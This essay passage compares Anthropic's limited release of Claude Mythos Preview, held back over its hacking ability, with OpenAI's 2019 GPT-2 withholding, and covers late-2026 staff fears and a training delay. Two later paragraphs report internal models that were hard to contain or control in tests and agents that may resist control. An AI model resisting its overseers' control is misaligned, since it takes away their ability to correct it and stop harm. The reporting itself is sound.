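Anthropic still withheld a model after dropping its pause commitment. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), it had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack software, limited access to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use.

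People often compare this decision with OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2, usually to suggest that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products. Amodei had a senior role in both, but the cases differ in most other respects.

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam | Attacks on software |
| Evidence at the start | Hand-picked samples of text | Results in finding and exploiting software flaws |
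| Early access to the strongest version | A few journalists, then chosen research groups | Selected organisations working on cyber defence |
| Outside checks | Studies by research partners; a copy by two students | A review of the public evidence by Epoch AI |
| What the company waited for | Signs of misuse, and research on the effects | Stronger safeguards against hacking |
| What the public got | The full weights | Hosted access, with some requests sent to a weaker model |
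| Time from announcement to general release | Nearly nine months | About two months |

The evidence for Mythos was better because hacking is easier to test than persuasion. An attack on software either works or fails, while a believable news story may have no effect on anyone. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the outside research group Epoch AI checked Anthropic's case using only published evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was less sure that the model was of much more practical use for finding them.

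The delay was also more useful. Jeremy Howard's analogy with warning developers about a software flaw was weak for GPT-2 but almost literally true of Mythos. The organisations with early access could find and fix flaws, and each repair would still protect them after the general release.

GPT-2 was more open to independent study than Mythos, because outsiders had its smaller versions throughout the delay. In April, outsiders needed Anthropic's permission to study Mythos.

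Amodei says the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions Amodei listed in Anthropic's defence were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Competitors later caught up. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about six months after the April announcement, and two students had taken roughly as long to copy GPT-2.

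### The doubts of November 2026

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that by late 2026, many employees at both companies no longer wanted to release their most powerful internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

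A release veto cannot prevent harm that a model does before anyone decides whether to release it. This limit did not matter in 2019, when a language model was no danger to anyone if nobody outside the laboratory could use it. But a model that works as an agent inside a company, and that may resist control, can do such harm.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It took both steps without waiting for competitors, a month after its prospectus had suggested that it would not slow down alone.

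Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
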